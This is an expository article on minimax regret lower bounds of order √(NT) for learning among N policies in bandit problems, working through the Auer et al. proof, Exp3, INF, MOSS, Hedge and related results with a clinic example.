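# Minimax regret lower bounds of order √(NT) for learning among N policies, and when they apply

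## Regret, policy classes and what a worst-case lower bound claims

In sequential learning, a learner has N policies, which are fixed rules for acting. In each of T rounds, it picks one policy and collects a reward. Its regret is how much less reward it collects in total than it would have by always following the best of the N policies. A lower bound on regret is a limit that no learning method can beat. The best-known lower bound is of order √(NT), and it applies to learners that see only the reward of the policy they just picked.

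*Bandit Algorithms*, by Lattimore and Szepesvári, traces the subject to a 1933 paper by William R. Thompson, who objected to medical trials that keep assigning treatments blindly as evidence about the drug accumulates. Suppose a clinic treats one patient a day and has ten candidate treatment rules. One rule prescribes drug A to everybody, and another prescribes drug A to patients under sixty and drug B to the rest. Each morning the clinic picks a rule, applies it to that day's patient, and records 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. It wants many patients to recover during the trial as well as a correct verdict at the end. Testing a poor rule can mean fewer recoveries, but if the clinic tests too little, it may spend a year on a rule that merely had a lucky first week. Theorists call this the trade-off between exploration and exploitation.

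In the simplest version, there is one policy for each action, and it always takes that action, so N equals the number of actions K. Researchers call the actions "arms" and the problem a multi-armed bandit, after the slot machine.

### Regret and its two averages

Let xₜ(i) be the reward, between 0 and 1, that policy i would earn in round t, and let iₜ be the policy the learner plays. Regret after T rounds is then

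R(T) = maxᵢ Σₜ xₜ(i) − Σₜ xₜ(iₜ).

Both the rewards and the learner's choices may be random, so one usually wants an average, and there are two ways to take it. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, define the expected regret as the average of R(T) itself:

E[ maxᵢ Σₜ xₜ(i) − Σₜ xₜ(iₜ) ].

The pseudo-regret has the maximum outside the average:

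maxᵢ E[ Σₜ xₜ(i) − Σₜ xₜ(iₜ) ].

Expected regret compares the learner with the policy that did best on the rewards that actually occurred, while pseudo-regret uses the policy with the highest expected reward.

Expected regret can be much larger than pseudo-regret. *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2026) gives an example in which every policy is a fair coin. Every learner earns T/2 on average, so the pseudo-regret is zero. But after T rounds one of the N coins will have come up heads more often than the rest, and expected regret compares the learner's reward with what that coin would have earned. The expected regret is roughly √(½ T ln N). For ten coins and 10,000 rounds it is about 77, and the formula overshoots this somewhat because there are so few coins. Better learning could not have reduced this regret, which is why work on random rewards with fixed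 means mostly uses pseudo-regret.

When the mean rewards are fixed, the gap Δᵢ of policy i is the best policy's mean reward per round minus policy i's. The pseudo-regret is then the sum, over all policies, of Δᵢ times the expected number of rounds in which the learner plays policy i. If a treatment rule cures one fewer patient in every ten than the best rule does, and the clinic uses it on fifty patients, it adds five lost recoveries to the total.

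Pseudo-regret never exceeds expected regret, so a lower bound on pseudo-regret is also a lower bound on expected regret. An upper bound on pseudo-regret, however, may not hold for expected regret.

Regret compares a learner with the best policy in a chosen class, so a regret bound means little unless one knows which policies are in the class. If all ten of a clinic's treatment rules are bad, the clinic can have zero regret and still treat its patients badly. Adding rules makes the benchmark more demanding, and eventually too demanding for any learner to keep regret small. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, point out that no gambler can keep regret small relative to every possible sequence of actions when the rewards are arbitrary.

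### What the learner sees, and what sets the rewards

With bandit feedback, the clinic observes how today's patient did under today's rule, but not how the same patient would have done under another. With full information, the learner sees after each round what every policy would have earned. Seldin's example is the stock market, where an investor can look up the next day how all the other stocks performed. Full information removes the need to explore, because the learner can evaluate a policy without playing it. There are also intermediate cases. For example, if two treatment rules would have given the same patient the same drug, one outcome is evidence about both.

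Theorists call whatever generates the rewards the adversary, even when it isn't hostile. An oblivious adversary sets the rewards without regard to the learner's choices, as if filling in a table with a row for each policy and a column for each round before play begins. The mildest example is the stochastic case, in which rewards are drawn independently from fixed distributions. An adaptive adversary can make rewards depend on the learner's past choices, as when bacteria grow resistant to whichever drug a clinic has been using. As Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi note, the distinction matters only for learners that randomise, because an adversary can work out a deterministic learner's choices in advance and fill in the table accordingly.

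Regret is harder to interpret against an adaptive adversary. The definition adds up what policy i would have earned in each round, given the history that the learner's own choices produced. Had the learner played policy i from the beginning, the history and the rewards would have been different. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, gives an example in which arm 2 looks much better as long as the learner plays arm 1, although arm 1 might have been better had the learner always played arm 2. A variant called policy regret instead uses the rewards that policy i would have earned if played from the beginning. Adaptive adversaries also affect how pseudo-regret relates to expected regret. According to *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits* (2016), an upper bound on pseudo-regret that holds for every choice of rewards is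 also an upper bound on expected regret if the adversary is oblivious, but not necessarily if it is adaptive.

### Minimax regret and the order of the quantifiers

Any learner does well in some environments and badly in others. To get a single number for the difficulty of a problem, one first takes each learner's worst case over a class 𝓔 of environments, and then the learner whose worst case is least bad:

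R*(T, 𝓔) = inf over learners, sup over environments in 𝓔, of R(T).

("Inf" and "sup" are the minimum and maximum, except that no learner or environment needs to attain them exactly.) This quantity is the minimax regret, which Lattimore and Szepesvári describe as the value of a game in which a protagonist proposes a learner and an antagonist inspects it, then picks the environment.

The decision rule also called "minimax regret" applies to a single choice under uncertainty and recommends the act whose largest possible regret is smallest. The quantity R*(T, 𝓔) instead measures how much reward even the best learner must lose over T rounds in some environment of the class.

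A lower bound of order √(NT) on this quantity means that there is a constant c > 0 such that, for every T ≥ N and every learner, some environment in the class makes the regret at least c√(NT). This environment may depend on both the learner and T.

The environment has to depend on the learner. If it were fixed first, the lower bound would be zero, because for any stochastic environment some learner plays the best policy from the first round and has no pseudo-regret. Slivkins gives the example of an algorithm that always plays arm 1, which is useless as a learning method but has no pseudo-regret when arm 1 is best. The environment can, however, be drawn at random instead of tailored to the learner. If one of the N policies is chosen at random to be slightly better than the others, every learner has regret of order √(NT) on average over the draw. The worst case therefore does not require an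 adversary who knows the learner's algorithm.

Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins showed in 1985 that regret can grow as slowly as the logarithm of T, far below √T. This does not contradict the minimax lower bound, because they fix the reward distributions before letting T grow, whereas the minimax bound allows the distributions to depend on T. Adversarial rewards in later work do not explain the difference, since the √T lower bound of Auer and colleagues also uses random rewards, with means that stay fixed over the T rounds.

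The hard environments for N policies have a gap of about √(N/T), so they change with the horizon. With ten treatment rules, the gap is 0.1 for 1,000 patients and 0.01 for 100,000. If the clinic stays in the environment with the 0.1 gap for all 100,000 patients, a good learner identifies the best rule early and loses little afterwards. The bound does not require any single environment to produce regret of order √(NT) at every horizon.

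The bound is for the worst case, and Slivkins stresses that a learner may still have low regret on many or even most other instances. Lattimore and Szepesvári doubt that one should look for the exactly minimax learner, because there is evidence that it may fail to exploit easy problems. They would prefer a learner that is nearly minimax and much better on easy problems.

### Telling two coins apart

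Lower-bound proofs need a way to express that a learner has not yet seen enough data to know which environment it is in. The usual tool is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two probability distributions p and q over the same outcomes it is

KL(p, q) = Σₓ p(x) ln( p(x)/q(x) ).

This is how much each observation favours p over q on average, on a logarithmic scale, when p is the true distribution. It is zero only if p and q are identical, and it is infinite if some outcome is possible under p but impossible under q. For example, a single tail is enough to show that a coin does not have two heads.

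The divergence between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability 0.55 is about 0.005. Divergence is not symmetric, but the two directions differ here only in the fifth decimal place. In general, a fair coin and a coin with heads probability ½ + Δ have a divergence of about 2Δ² when Δ is small. Because Δ is squared, halving the gap between the coins cuts the evidence in each flip to a quarter.

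Two properties of KL divergence turn this into a bound on sample size. First, divergence adds up over independent observations, so the divergence for n flips is n times that for one. Second, Pinsker's inequality limits how much the probability of any event A can differ between the two distributions, with 2(p(A) − q(A))² ≤ KL(p, q). Let A be the event that some test, applied to n flips, declares the coin biased. A test that is right 99 per cent of the time for either coin needs p(A) ≥ 0.99 and q(A) ≤ 0.01, a difference of at least 0.98. So n × 0.005 must be at least 2(0.98)² ≈ 1.92, which requires at least about 380 flips. The true requirement is closer to 2,200, so the constant is loose, but the scale 1/Δ² is correct. The argument applies to every possible test, which is why Slivkins and others build lower bounds on it.

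With bandit feedback, the learner sees a reward only for the policy it chooses. A clinic, for example, gains evidence about a treatment rule only on the days it uses that rule.

### Carrying a bound from a simple problem to a rich one

Many lower bounds for complicated learning problems come from embedding a simpler problem in the complicated one. Suppose every environment in a class 𝓔 also belongs to a larger class 𝓔′. Any learner's worst-case regret over 𝓔′ is then at least as large as its worst-case regret over 𝓔. Because this holds for every learner, R*(T, 𝓔) ≤ R*(T, 𝓔′), so enlarging a class cannot lower its minimax regret. For example, a clinic that reads each patient's record may face a run of patients whose records are all identical, so a lower bound on regret for that case also applies to the clinic's general problem.

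The step needs a little care when the two classes define regret differently, as they sometimes do. Kandasamy, Li and Liu (2024), in *Lecture 21*, explain it for stochastic rewards inside the adversarial class. If the whole table of rewards is drawn at random from a hard stochastic environment, the policy that proves best in hindsight earns, on average, at least as much as the policy with the best mean. Average regret in the adversarial sense is therefore no smaller than the stochastic pseudo-regret. If regret averages at least L over random tables, at least one table gives regret of L or more, and an adversary can use that table. *Information Capacity Regret Bounds for Bandits with Mediator Feedback* (2024) uses the same reduction for learners that choose among policies which in turn choose actions.

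Embedding a simple problem in a larger class is an easy way to prove a lower bound, but the bound reflects only the difficulty of the simple problem. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025), for example, needs to prove its lower bound for only two actions, because in a game with more actions, all but one can be given the same distribution of costs. The bound is valid for the larger game, but it doesn't capture any difficulty the additional actions might cause. Similarly, one can derive a √(NT) bound for a class of problems with hidden states or long sequences of decisions by embedding an ordinary N-armed bandit in it. The proof shows that the class contains a hard bandit, but gives no evidence that the hidden states add to the difficulty. The true minimax regret of the class may be much higher than the embedded bound, and a narrower class that excludes the embedded bandit may have much lower regret.

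### From regret to sample size

Dividing regret by T gives the average loss per round. If regret is of order √(NT), the average loss is of order √(N/T), and it falls to ε once T reaches about N/ε². For the clinic with ten rules, ignoring constant factors, reducing the average loss to 0.05 recoveries per patient takes 4,000 patients, or eleven years at one a day. Reducing it to 0.01 takes 100,000 patients. Likewise, if the lower bound on worst-case regret is c√(NT), no learner can guarantee an average loss below ε before round c²N/ε².

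When regret is of order T^(2/3), reducing the average regret per round to ε takes on the order of 1/ε³ rounds, compared with 1/ε² when regret is of order √T. Cutting the average regret to a tenth therefore takes 1,000 times as many rounds, rather than 100. If regret is proportional to T, the average regret never falls below a fixed level.

An upper bound on regret over a whole run can be converted into a guarantee for a single recommended policy. Slivkins sets it as an exercise to turn a learner with regret at most f(T) into a method that names one policy at the end, with an expected gap of at most f(T)/T, and warns that naming the last policy played, or the one with the highest observed average, does not seem to work in general. Naming the policy played in a uniformly random one of the T rounds does work, because its expected gap is exactly the average regret per round. A lower bound on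 regret does not restrict a learner judged only on its final recommendation, because that learner can test bad policies without penalty. Slivkins proves separately that such a learner also needs a number of rounds of order N/ε² in the worst case to identify, with high probability, a policy that is better than the rest by a margin of order ε.

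## One reward seen per round: why regret grows as √(NT)

Suppose a clinic has two treatment rules. The first is known to cure half the patients. The second is new, and its cure rate differs from one half by Δ, but the clinic doesn't know in which direction. Finding out requires trying the new rule on about 1/Δ² patients. If the new rule is worse, the clinic loses Δ recoveries per test patient on average, or about 1/Δ in total. If the clinic skips the test and the new rule is better, it loses ΔT recoveries over T patients.

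Suppose there are 10,000 patients. At a gap of 0.1, the clinic needs about 100 patients for the test and loses about ten recoveries. At a gap of 0.001, it could use the wrong rule on everybody and still lose only ten. The worst gap is in between, at 0.01, where the test would take all 10,000 patients and using the wrong rule on everybody would lose 100 recoveries. Ignoring constants, the loss for a gap Δ and T patients is the smaller of 1/Δ and ΔT. It reaches its maximum of √T when the two are equal, at Δ = 1/√T.

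The learner has to divide its T rounds among N policies. An even split gives each policy T/N plays, which is enough to detect a gap of about √(N/T) but not a much smaller one. If the learner misses a gap of that size and plays a worse policy for T rounds, its regret is √(N/T) × T = √(NT). This argument is only a heuristic, because the learner doesn't have to split its rounds evenly. It can drop policies that start badly and return to them later, and a proof has to cover every such scheme.

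### The proof for N policies

The proof below is essentially the one Auer and colleagues published. It compares N + 1 environments. In the base environment, each policy's reward is 1 with probability ½ and 0 otherwise, independently in every round. In variant i, policy i's reward is 1 with probability ½ + Δ, and the other policies are unchanged.

Fix any learner, and let nᵢ be the number of rounds in which it plays policy i. Write E₀ for an average in the base environment and Eᵢ for an average in variant i. In variant i, each round that the learner spends on another policy costs Δ, so its regret is

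Δ(T − Eᵢ[nᵢ]).

To do well in variant i, the learner must therefore play policy i in most rounds. In the base environment, the expected play counts E₀[n₁], …, E₀[n_N] add up to T, so at least one of them is T/N or less. The rest of the proof shows that the learner cannot play the corresponding policy much more often in that policy's own variant, because the rewards there look almost the same as in the base environment.

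The learner's history is the full record of its choices and rewards. How different are the histories from the two environments? The probability of a history is a product with two factors per round, one for the learner's choice and one for the reward. Given the same past, the learner chooses in the same way in both environments, so the factors for its choices cancel when one takes the ratio. The reward factors also cancel in every round in which it plays a policy other than i. Only the plays of policy i contribute to the divergence, which gives

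KL(base, variant i) = E₀[nᵢ] × kl(Δ), with kl(Δ) = −½ ln(1 − 4Δ²).

Here kl(Δ) is the divergence between a fair coin and a coin with heads probability ½ + Δ. For Δ up to ¼, kl(Δ) is at most 2.31Δ². Bandit feedback enters the proof through E₀[nᵢ]. If the learner saw the rewards of all policies, every round would provide evidence about policy i, and T would replace E₀[nᵢ].

The order of the two arguments also matters. With the base environment first, the formula contains the expected number of times the learner plays the policy in that environment, which is small for a policy it rarely plays. With the variant first, the formula would instead contain Eᵢ[nᵢ], the expected number of plays in the variant. That could be close to T, and the bound would no longer depend on N.

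By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event differs between the two environments by at most √(KL/2). The number nᵢ is not an event, but its average is the sum, over k from 1 to T, of the probability that nᵢ is at least k. Each of these T probabilities can rise by at most √(KL/2), so

Eᵢ[nᵢ] ≤ E₀[nᵢ] + T√(KL/2) ≤ E₀[nᵢ] + cΔT√(E₀[nᵢ]),

where c is at most 1.08, and close to 1 when Δ is small. For a policy with E₀[nᵢ] ≤ T/N, the regret in its variant is then at least

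ΔT(1 − 1/N − cΔ√(T/N)).

The factor ΔT is what the learner would lose by never playing the good policy. The term 1/N accounts for the times it plays that policy without any evidence, and the last term is an upper bound on what it can gain by learning.

Averaging the regret over all N variants gives the same bound without identifying which policy the learner neglects. Because the square root is concave, the average of √(E₀[nᵢ]) is at most the square root of the average of E₀[nᵢ], which is √(T/N). The averaged regret therefore satisfies the bound above, so a variant drawn at random is hard for every learner.

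A larger gap Δ increases the regret from each mistake but also makes the good policy easier to find. We choose Δ = ¼√(N/T), which makes the term cΔ√(T/N) at most 0.27. Since 1/N is at most ½, the bracket is at least 0.23, and the regret is at least 0.057√(NT).

Auer and colleagues round this down. Their theorem holds for every N ≥ 2 and every T, and gives a regret of at least

(1/20) × min{√(NT), T}.

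The first term in the minimum applies when T ≥ N. When T < N, the learner can't try every policy. Even with a gap of ¼, it then fails to find the good policy in most cases, so regret is proportional to T.

The lower bound also applies to randomised learners. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi treat such a learner as one that draws all its random numbers before play begins and then acts deterministically. The averaged bound holds for each possible draw, so it holds on average over the draws. They say they know of no way to prove bandit lower bounds without KL divergence.

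Auer and colleagues point out that the theorem also rules out regret of order √T times a power of ln N, even if √T is replaced by T raised to a larger exponent less than 1. If N = T, the theorem gives a regret of at least T/20, which exceeds any such bound when T is large enough. With full information, by contrast, regret of order √(T log N) is achievable.

The constant in the lower bound depends on how noisy the rewards are. For Gaussian rewards with standard deviation σ and means between −M and M, *Toward the Optimal Regret-Instability Trade-off in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) gives a lower bound of √(NT) times the smaller of σ/8 and M/4. When σ is below 2M, halving it halves the bound. If each policy's reward were fixed, the learner could play each policy once and then stay with the best.

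### A hundred policies and a million rounds

With N = 100 policies and T = 1,000,000 rounds, √(N/T) is 0.01 and √(NT) is 10,000. In the hard environments, 99 policies give a reward half the time and one gives a reward about 51 per cent of the time.

If the learner divides its million rounds evenly, it plays each policy 10,000 times. The observed success rate of a fair coin after 10,000 flips has a standard error of 0.005, so a gap of 0.01 is two standard errors. Among 99 fair coins, about two will by chance show a success rate of 51 per cent or more. The learner would therefore still have a few candidates for the best policy after losing 9,900 successes. A learner that concentrates on promising policies can reduce this loss, but the lower bound limits the reduction.

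At a gap of 0.01, the bound from the proof is useless because the bracket is 1 − 0.01 − 1 = −0.01. Pinsker's inequality is too crude here to rule out the learner finding the good policy almost immediately. At a gap of 0.005, the bracket is 0.49, so the regret is at least 0.005 × 1,000,000 × 0.49 = 2,450. This is almost exactly the best bound the formula can give, while the rounded constant of 1/20 gives only 500.

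Always playing the best policy would earn about 505,000, so a loss of 2,450 is roughly half a per cent. The worst-case loss is no larger because the gap between policies must be small to keep the learner from finding the best one, and with a small gap each mistake loses little reward.

### Exp3: estimating the rewards that the learner did not see

A lower bound could be too weak, so showing that it is nearly tight requires an algorithm whose regret comes close to it. Auer and colleagues supplied one called Exp3, short for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation". It assumes only that rewards lie between 0 and 1.

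Exp3 keeps a weight for each policy, starting at 1. In most rounds it draws a policy with probability proportional to the weights, and in a small fraction γ of rounds it draws one uniformly at random. It estimates the drawn policy's reward in that round by dividing the reward it receives by the overall probability of drawing that policy, and it sets the estimate for every other policy to zero. It then multiplies the drawn policy's weight by the exponential of γ/N times the estimate.

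Dividing the observed reward by the probability of playing the policy corrects for how rarely the learner plays it. Suppose the learner plays a policy with probability 1/100 and the policy would pay 1. The estimate is 100 with probability 1/100 and 0 otherwise, so it averages 1, the true reward. The estimates are noisy, but they are correct on average for every policy in every round, including those the learner did not play.

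The uniform draws protect policies that start badly. Without them, a policy with low early rewards could lose nearly all its probability, and the learner might never detect a later improvement. In the running example, the recommended γ is about 0.016, so Exp3 draws uniformly in about 1.6 per cent of rounds. Its regret is at most 2.63√(NT ln N), or about 56,000.

Seldin presents a simpler version that works with losses (1 minus the reward) and needs no uniform draws. When a policy incurs a loss its weight falls, and the share of all the others rises automatically, so policies that the learner has not played for a while come back into use. With a learning rate η, which controls how strongly the weights react, the regret is at most

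(ln N)/η + ηNT/2.

The first term is the regret from starting with equal weights and having to shift them towards the best policy. The second comes from the noise in the estimates. If the learner plays policy i with probability pᵢ, the squared estimate for that policy averages at most 1/pᵢ, which can be very large when pᵢ is small. But the bound multiplies this average by pᵢ, so each policy contributes at most 1 and all of them together at most N. With full information, the corresponding sum is at most 1. The second term therefore has a factor of N because the learner sees only one reward per round, which is also why the T plays had to be divided among N policies in the lower bound.

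The best choice of η makes the two terms equal and gives a regret of at most √(2NT ln N), which is about 30,300 for 100 policies and a million rounds. Exp3's bound has an extra factor of √(ln N) compared with √(NT), and Auer and colleagues left closing this gap as an open problem.

### Removing the logarithm

Audibert and Bubeck closed the gap in 2009 in *Minimax policies for adversarial and stochastic bandits*. Their algorithm, INF ("implicitly normalized forecaster"), uses the same reward estimates as Exp3 but converts them into probabilities differently. It sets a reference level slightly above the highest estimated total reward, and gives each policy a probability that depends on how far its estimated total lies below this level. It chooses the level so that the probabilities add up to 1. There is usually no formula for the level, but it is easy to find numerically because the sum of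 the probabilities falls as the level rises.

If the probability falls exponentially with the distance, INF becomes Exp3. Audibert and Bubeck instead let it fall as a power of the distance. With an inverse-square rule, for example, a policy three times as far below the level as another has one ninth of its probability. Policies that are far behind get almost no probability under an exponential rule, but under the power rule they are still played occasionally, which makes the estimates less noisy.

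The gain is visible in the inverse-square case. A standard analysis for losses bounds the regret by

2√N/η + η√N × T.

The first term is larger than in Exp3, with 2√N in place of ln N, but the noise term has √N in place of N/2. Balancing the two gives √(8NT), with no logarithm. According to Seldin, the refined form of the algorithm is now called Tsallis-INF, after later work with Julian Zimmert.

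The original constants were much larger. Audibert and Bubeck report a bound of 15√(NT) for one version, which is 150,000 in the running example, far worse than Exp3's guarantee. The factor 15 is smaller than Exp3's √(2 ln N) only when N exceeds about 10⁴⁸. Their result settled how the minimax regret grows, but it gave no practical reason to switch from Exp3. With the constant √8, the guarantee is better than Exp3's from N = 55 onwards, though the two are still close at N = 100.

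The same paper contains a second algorithm, MOSS, for rewards drawn independently from fixed distributions. It plays the policy with the highest index, where the index of a policy that the learner has played s times is

observed average + √( max{ln(T/(Ns)), 0} / s ).

The second part is a bonus for uncertainty. With 100 policies and a million rounds, it is 0.21 after 100 plays and 0.05 after 1,000. It reaches zero after 10,000 plays, which is T/N, the number each policy would get in an even split. In earlier index methods, the bonus depends on ln T however often the learner has played the policy, and their known worst-case bounds contain an extra √(ln T). Audibert and Bubeck prove a bound of 49√(NT) for MOSS and say that careful tuning reduces the constant to 5.7.

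| Result for N = 100, T = 1,000,000 | Rewards | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound with constant 1/20 (Auer and colleagues) | independent | at least 500 |
| Lower bound with gap 0.005 | independent | at least 2,450 |
| Inverse-square weights, later analysis | arbitrary | at most 28,300 |
| Exp3 for losses (Seldin) | arbitrary | at most 30,300 |
| Exp3, original version (Auer and colleagues) | arbitrary | at most 56,000 |
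| MOSS, tuned (Audibert and Bubeck) | independent | at most 57,000 |
| INF, 2009 version (Audibert and Bubeck) | arbitrary | at most 150,000 |

The minimax regret in this example therefore lies between 2,450 and 28,300. The upper bound is about twelve times the lower bound, and this ratio stays roughly the same as N and T grow.

### Why independent random rewards are already the worst case

Minimax pseudo-regret grows at the same rate whether the rewards come from biased coins or from an adversary who can choose any rewards. The lower bound uses only independent coin flips, while the upper bound for INF holds for every adversary, even one that reacts to the learner's past choices. Both bounds are of order √(NT), so the same order holds for every class of environments between these two extremes.

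The adversary seems to gain so little because algorithms such as Exp3 don't rely on rewards staying the same over time. Exp3's estimate for a round is correct on average whatever the reward is, and its analysis never uses a policy's past rewards to predict future ones. Noise does hurt the learner, but a fair coin already has the largest variance possible for a reward between 0 and 1.

Audibert and Bubeck later removed the logarithm for expected regret as well, when the adversary is oblivious. They conjectured, as Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report, that it cannot be removed when the adversary is adaptive.

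### When several policies are equally good

The proof hides a single good policy among N. Many problems have several equally good answers, and then the learner doesn't need to find a particular one. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Bandits with Multiple Optimal Arms*, work out the minimax regret when exactly A of the N policies are optimal and the learner knows A. Up to logarithmic factors it is

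(N − A)/√(NA) × √T.

For 100 policies and a million rounds, this is 9,900 when one policy is optimal, 1,500 when 25 are, and about 10 when 99 are.

The algorithm behind the upper bound picks a random subset of the policies, just large enough to contain an optimal one with high probability, and runs an ordinary bandit algorithm on it. When 99 out of 100 policies are optimal, even a subset of two works. With probability 98 per cent, both policies are optimal and the regret is zero. In the other 2 per cent of cases, the learner has to find the better of two policies, and its regret is of order √T. The average regret is therefore low, but the regret is occasionally large. Ji and colleagues prove that this is true of every algorithm with such a low average.

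Their lower bound for small A compares two environments. In the first, the A policies in a set S₀ give slightly higher rewards than the rest. In the second, a different set S₁ of A policies, which the learner rarely plays in the first environment, gives even higher rewards than S₀. A learner that can't tell the environments apart must incur regret in one of them, because no policy is optimal in both.

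This argument breaks down when more than half of the policies are optimal in each environment. Any two sets of optimal policies then overlap, so a learner could play a policy from the overlap without finding out which environment it faces. Failing to identify the environment causes regret only if no single policy is optimal in all the environments the learner confuses. Ji and colleagues therefore compare a larger collection of environments, in which no policy is optimal everywhere.

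A learner that doesn't know the number of optimal policies, A, cannot achieve the best rate for every value of A. If its regret is nearly the best possible when A policies are optimal, then its regret when only B are optimal, with B much smaller than A, is about √(A/B) times the best possible. For example, a learner tuned for 25 optimal policies out of 100 would have about five times the best possible regret, up to logarithmic factors, if only one policy were optimal.

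### A derivation from bits of information

Shufaro, Merlis and colleagues (2024), in *On Bits and Bandits*, reach the √(NT) bound by another route. They assume that the environment is drawn from a known probability distribution, the prior, and average the regret over it to get the Bayesian regret. By a minimax theorem, the best learner's Bayesian regret under the hardest prior equals the minimax regret, so a lower bound on one is a lower bound on the other. The proof above used the same idea by drawing one of the N variants at random.

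Their main tool is Fano's inequality. Suppose one of M options is correct, each with equal probability, and the data carry I bits of information about which one it is. Any guess based on the data is then wrong with probability at least

1 − (I + 1)/log₂ M.

For instance, with 1,024 options and four bits of information, the guess is wrong at least half the time. Shufaro and colleagues apply this to a set of M decisions, any two of which differ by at least ε in a measure tied to their rewards. A learner that hasn't identified the best decision loses about ε/2 per round, so its regret is at least (εT/2)(1 − (I + 1)/log₂ M).

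Identifying one policy out of 100 takes fewer than seven bits, which is too little to produce a factor of N. The proof therefore uses randomised decisions, which are probability distributions over the N policies. At least 2^(N−1) of these distributions are close to one another but still sufficiently different. Identifying one of them takes N − 1 bits, or 99 bits for 100 policies. In T rounds, the learner can collect at most a constant times ε²T of information. Choosing ε of order √(N/T) keeps this limit at a third of the bits needed, and the regret is then of order √(NT).

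The approach can be used to study how outside information affects regret. Shufaro and colleagues give a lower bound of order √(NT × (log N)/R) for a learner that collects at most R bits about which policy is best. In their simulation with eight policies, the algorithms that gathered information faster also had lower regret.

However, the derivation explains the factor N less convincingly than the direct proof does. Its steps never use the fact that the learner sees only one reward per round, so they would be the same with full information, where regret of order √(T log N) is achievable. The difference must therefore come from the constants that link rewards, decisions and information, which would have to depend on N. In the direct proof, the restriction to one reward per round enters explicitly through the factor E₀[nᵢ].

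The symbol |Π| also needs care in Shufaro and colleagues' treatment of Markov decision processes (MDPs), where each episode has several steps and the learner sees a state at each step and takes an action that influences the next state. They define Π as the set of all deterministic policies, each of which prescribes an action for every state at every step. With S states, H steps and K actions, there are K^(SH) such policies. To obtain their lower bound of √(HSKT) for MDPs, however, they substitute |Π| = HSK, which is the number of combinations of a step, a state and an action rather than the number of policies.

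The two counts can differ greatly. With ten states, five steps and two actions, HSK is 100, but the number of policies is 2⁵⁰, about a quadrillion. Over a million episodes, √(HSKT) is 10,000, the same as in the running example. Using the number of policies in place of HSK would give a regret of more than 30 billion. This is impossible because the authors assume that the total reward in an episode is at most 1, so regret over a million episodes can't exceed a million.

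The rate √(HSKT) is sound, and the paper lists it as optimal based on earlier work, but it doesn't follow from putting the number of policies into √(|Π|T). That formula applies when playing one policy reveals nothing about the others. Two policies in an MDP may prescribe the same action in almost every state, so an episode played with one also provides evidence about the other.

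## Feedback that informs on several policies at once

With full information, the learner does not have to divide its T observations among the N policies, and the minimax regret is of order √(T ln N). For 100 policies and a million rounds, this is about 2,100, compared with 10,000 for √(NT). Many problems lie between these extremes because each round informs the learner about some policies but not all.

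### The luckiest of N policies

Suppose again that each policy's reward in each round is a fair coin flip. Even with full information, the learner earns T/2 on average, so its expected regret is the expected amount by which the luckiest policy's total reward exceeds T/2.

After T flips, a policy's total has a standard deviation of √T/2 around its mean of T/2, and its distribution is close to normal. The probability that a normal variable exceeds its mean by z standard deviations is roughly e^(−z²/2). Among N policies, about one should therefore reach the z at which N × e^(−z²/2) = 1, which is z = √(2 ln N). The best policy's lead over T/2 is then about

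√(2 ln N) × √T/2 = √((T/2) ln N).

The ratio of the true expected lead to this formula tends to 1 if T grows first and N afterwards. If T is fixed and N grows, the formula eventually fails because it exceeds T/2, the largest lead any policy can have. For 100 policies and a million rounds, the formula gives 1,517, while the true expected lead is about 1,254.

The lower bound also holds for pseudo-regret when an adversary sets the rewards, even though the pseudo-regret of these coins is zero. An oblivious adversary can choose a table of rewards on which the learner's regret is at least the average, 1,254. Expected regret and pseudo-regret are the same when the table is fixed.

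### Hedge and the origin of the logarithm

The Hedge algorithm attains this bound. It plays each policy with probability proportional to e^(−ηL), where L is the policy's total loss so far and η is the learning rate. Exp3 applies the same rule to estimated losses, while Hedge can use the true losses because the feedback includes every policy's loss. In the running example, the best η is about 0.006. At that rate, a policy with 114 more losses than another is half as likely to be played, and one with 1,000 more is about 1/430 as likely.

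The proof follows the total weight W, which is the sum of e^(−ηL) over all policies. It starts at N. In each round, W shrinks by a factor equal to the average of e^(−η × loss) under the learner's current probabilities. By a standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, the logarithm of this factor is at most −η times the learner's expected loss, plus η²/8. After T rounds, therefore,

ln W ≤ ln N − η × (learner's expected loss) + η²T/8.

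But W is at least the weight of the best policy alone, so ln W ≥ −η × (best policy's loss). Combining the two gives

regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The upper bound is smallest when η = √(8 ln N/T), where it equals √((T/2) ln N). This matches the lower bound, including the constant. Seldin calls such an exact match extremely rare.

N enters this proof only through the starting weight. The best policy starts with 1/N of the total weight, and its weight relative to a worse policy grows exponentially with the difference in their losses, so making up for the small starting share takes a difference proportional to ln N. Increasing N from 100 to 10,000 raises the full-information bound from 1,517 to 2,146, whereas it multiplies √(NT), the rate with bandit feedback, by ten.

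The logarithm also appears when one policy is better than the rest by a gap Δ. After t rounds of full information, the better policy leads by Δt on average, while chance raises the total of the luckiest other policy by about √((t/2) ln N). The better policy stands out once Δt exceeds this amount, after about (ln N)/(2Δ²) rounds. With bandit feedback, the learner needs on the order of N/Δ² rounds.

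Under bandit feedback, the learner sees only one reward per round and must play a policy to see its reward. Seldin sets an exercise that keeps the first restriction but lets the learner play one policy while observing another. If the gaps are fixed and the rewards independent, regret then stops growing with T. The worst-case rate is still √(NT), because the learner has only T observations for N policies.

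### Policies that share actions

A clinic may have 100 treatment rules but only ten drugs. For each patient, it looks up what every rule prescribes, gives one drug, and records the outcome, which is evidence about every rule that prescribed that drug. This problem is called bandits with expert advice, and the rules are the "experts". In general, there are N policies and K actions, and the learner sees every policy's recommendation but only the reward of the action it takes.

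Auer and colleagues proposed the Exp4 algorithm for this problem. Exp4 keeps a weight for each policy and plays each action with probability equal to the share of the total weight on policies that prescribe it. Suppose policies with 20 per cent of the weight prescribe drug A, the clinic gives drug A, and the patient doesn't recover. Exp4 then assigns each of these policies an estimated loss of 1/0.2 = 5, assigns the others a loss of 0, and updates all the weights as Hedge would.

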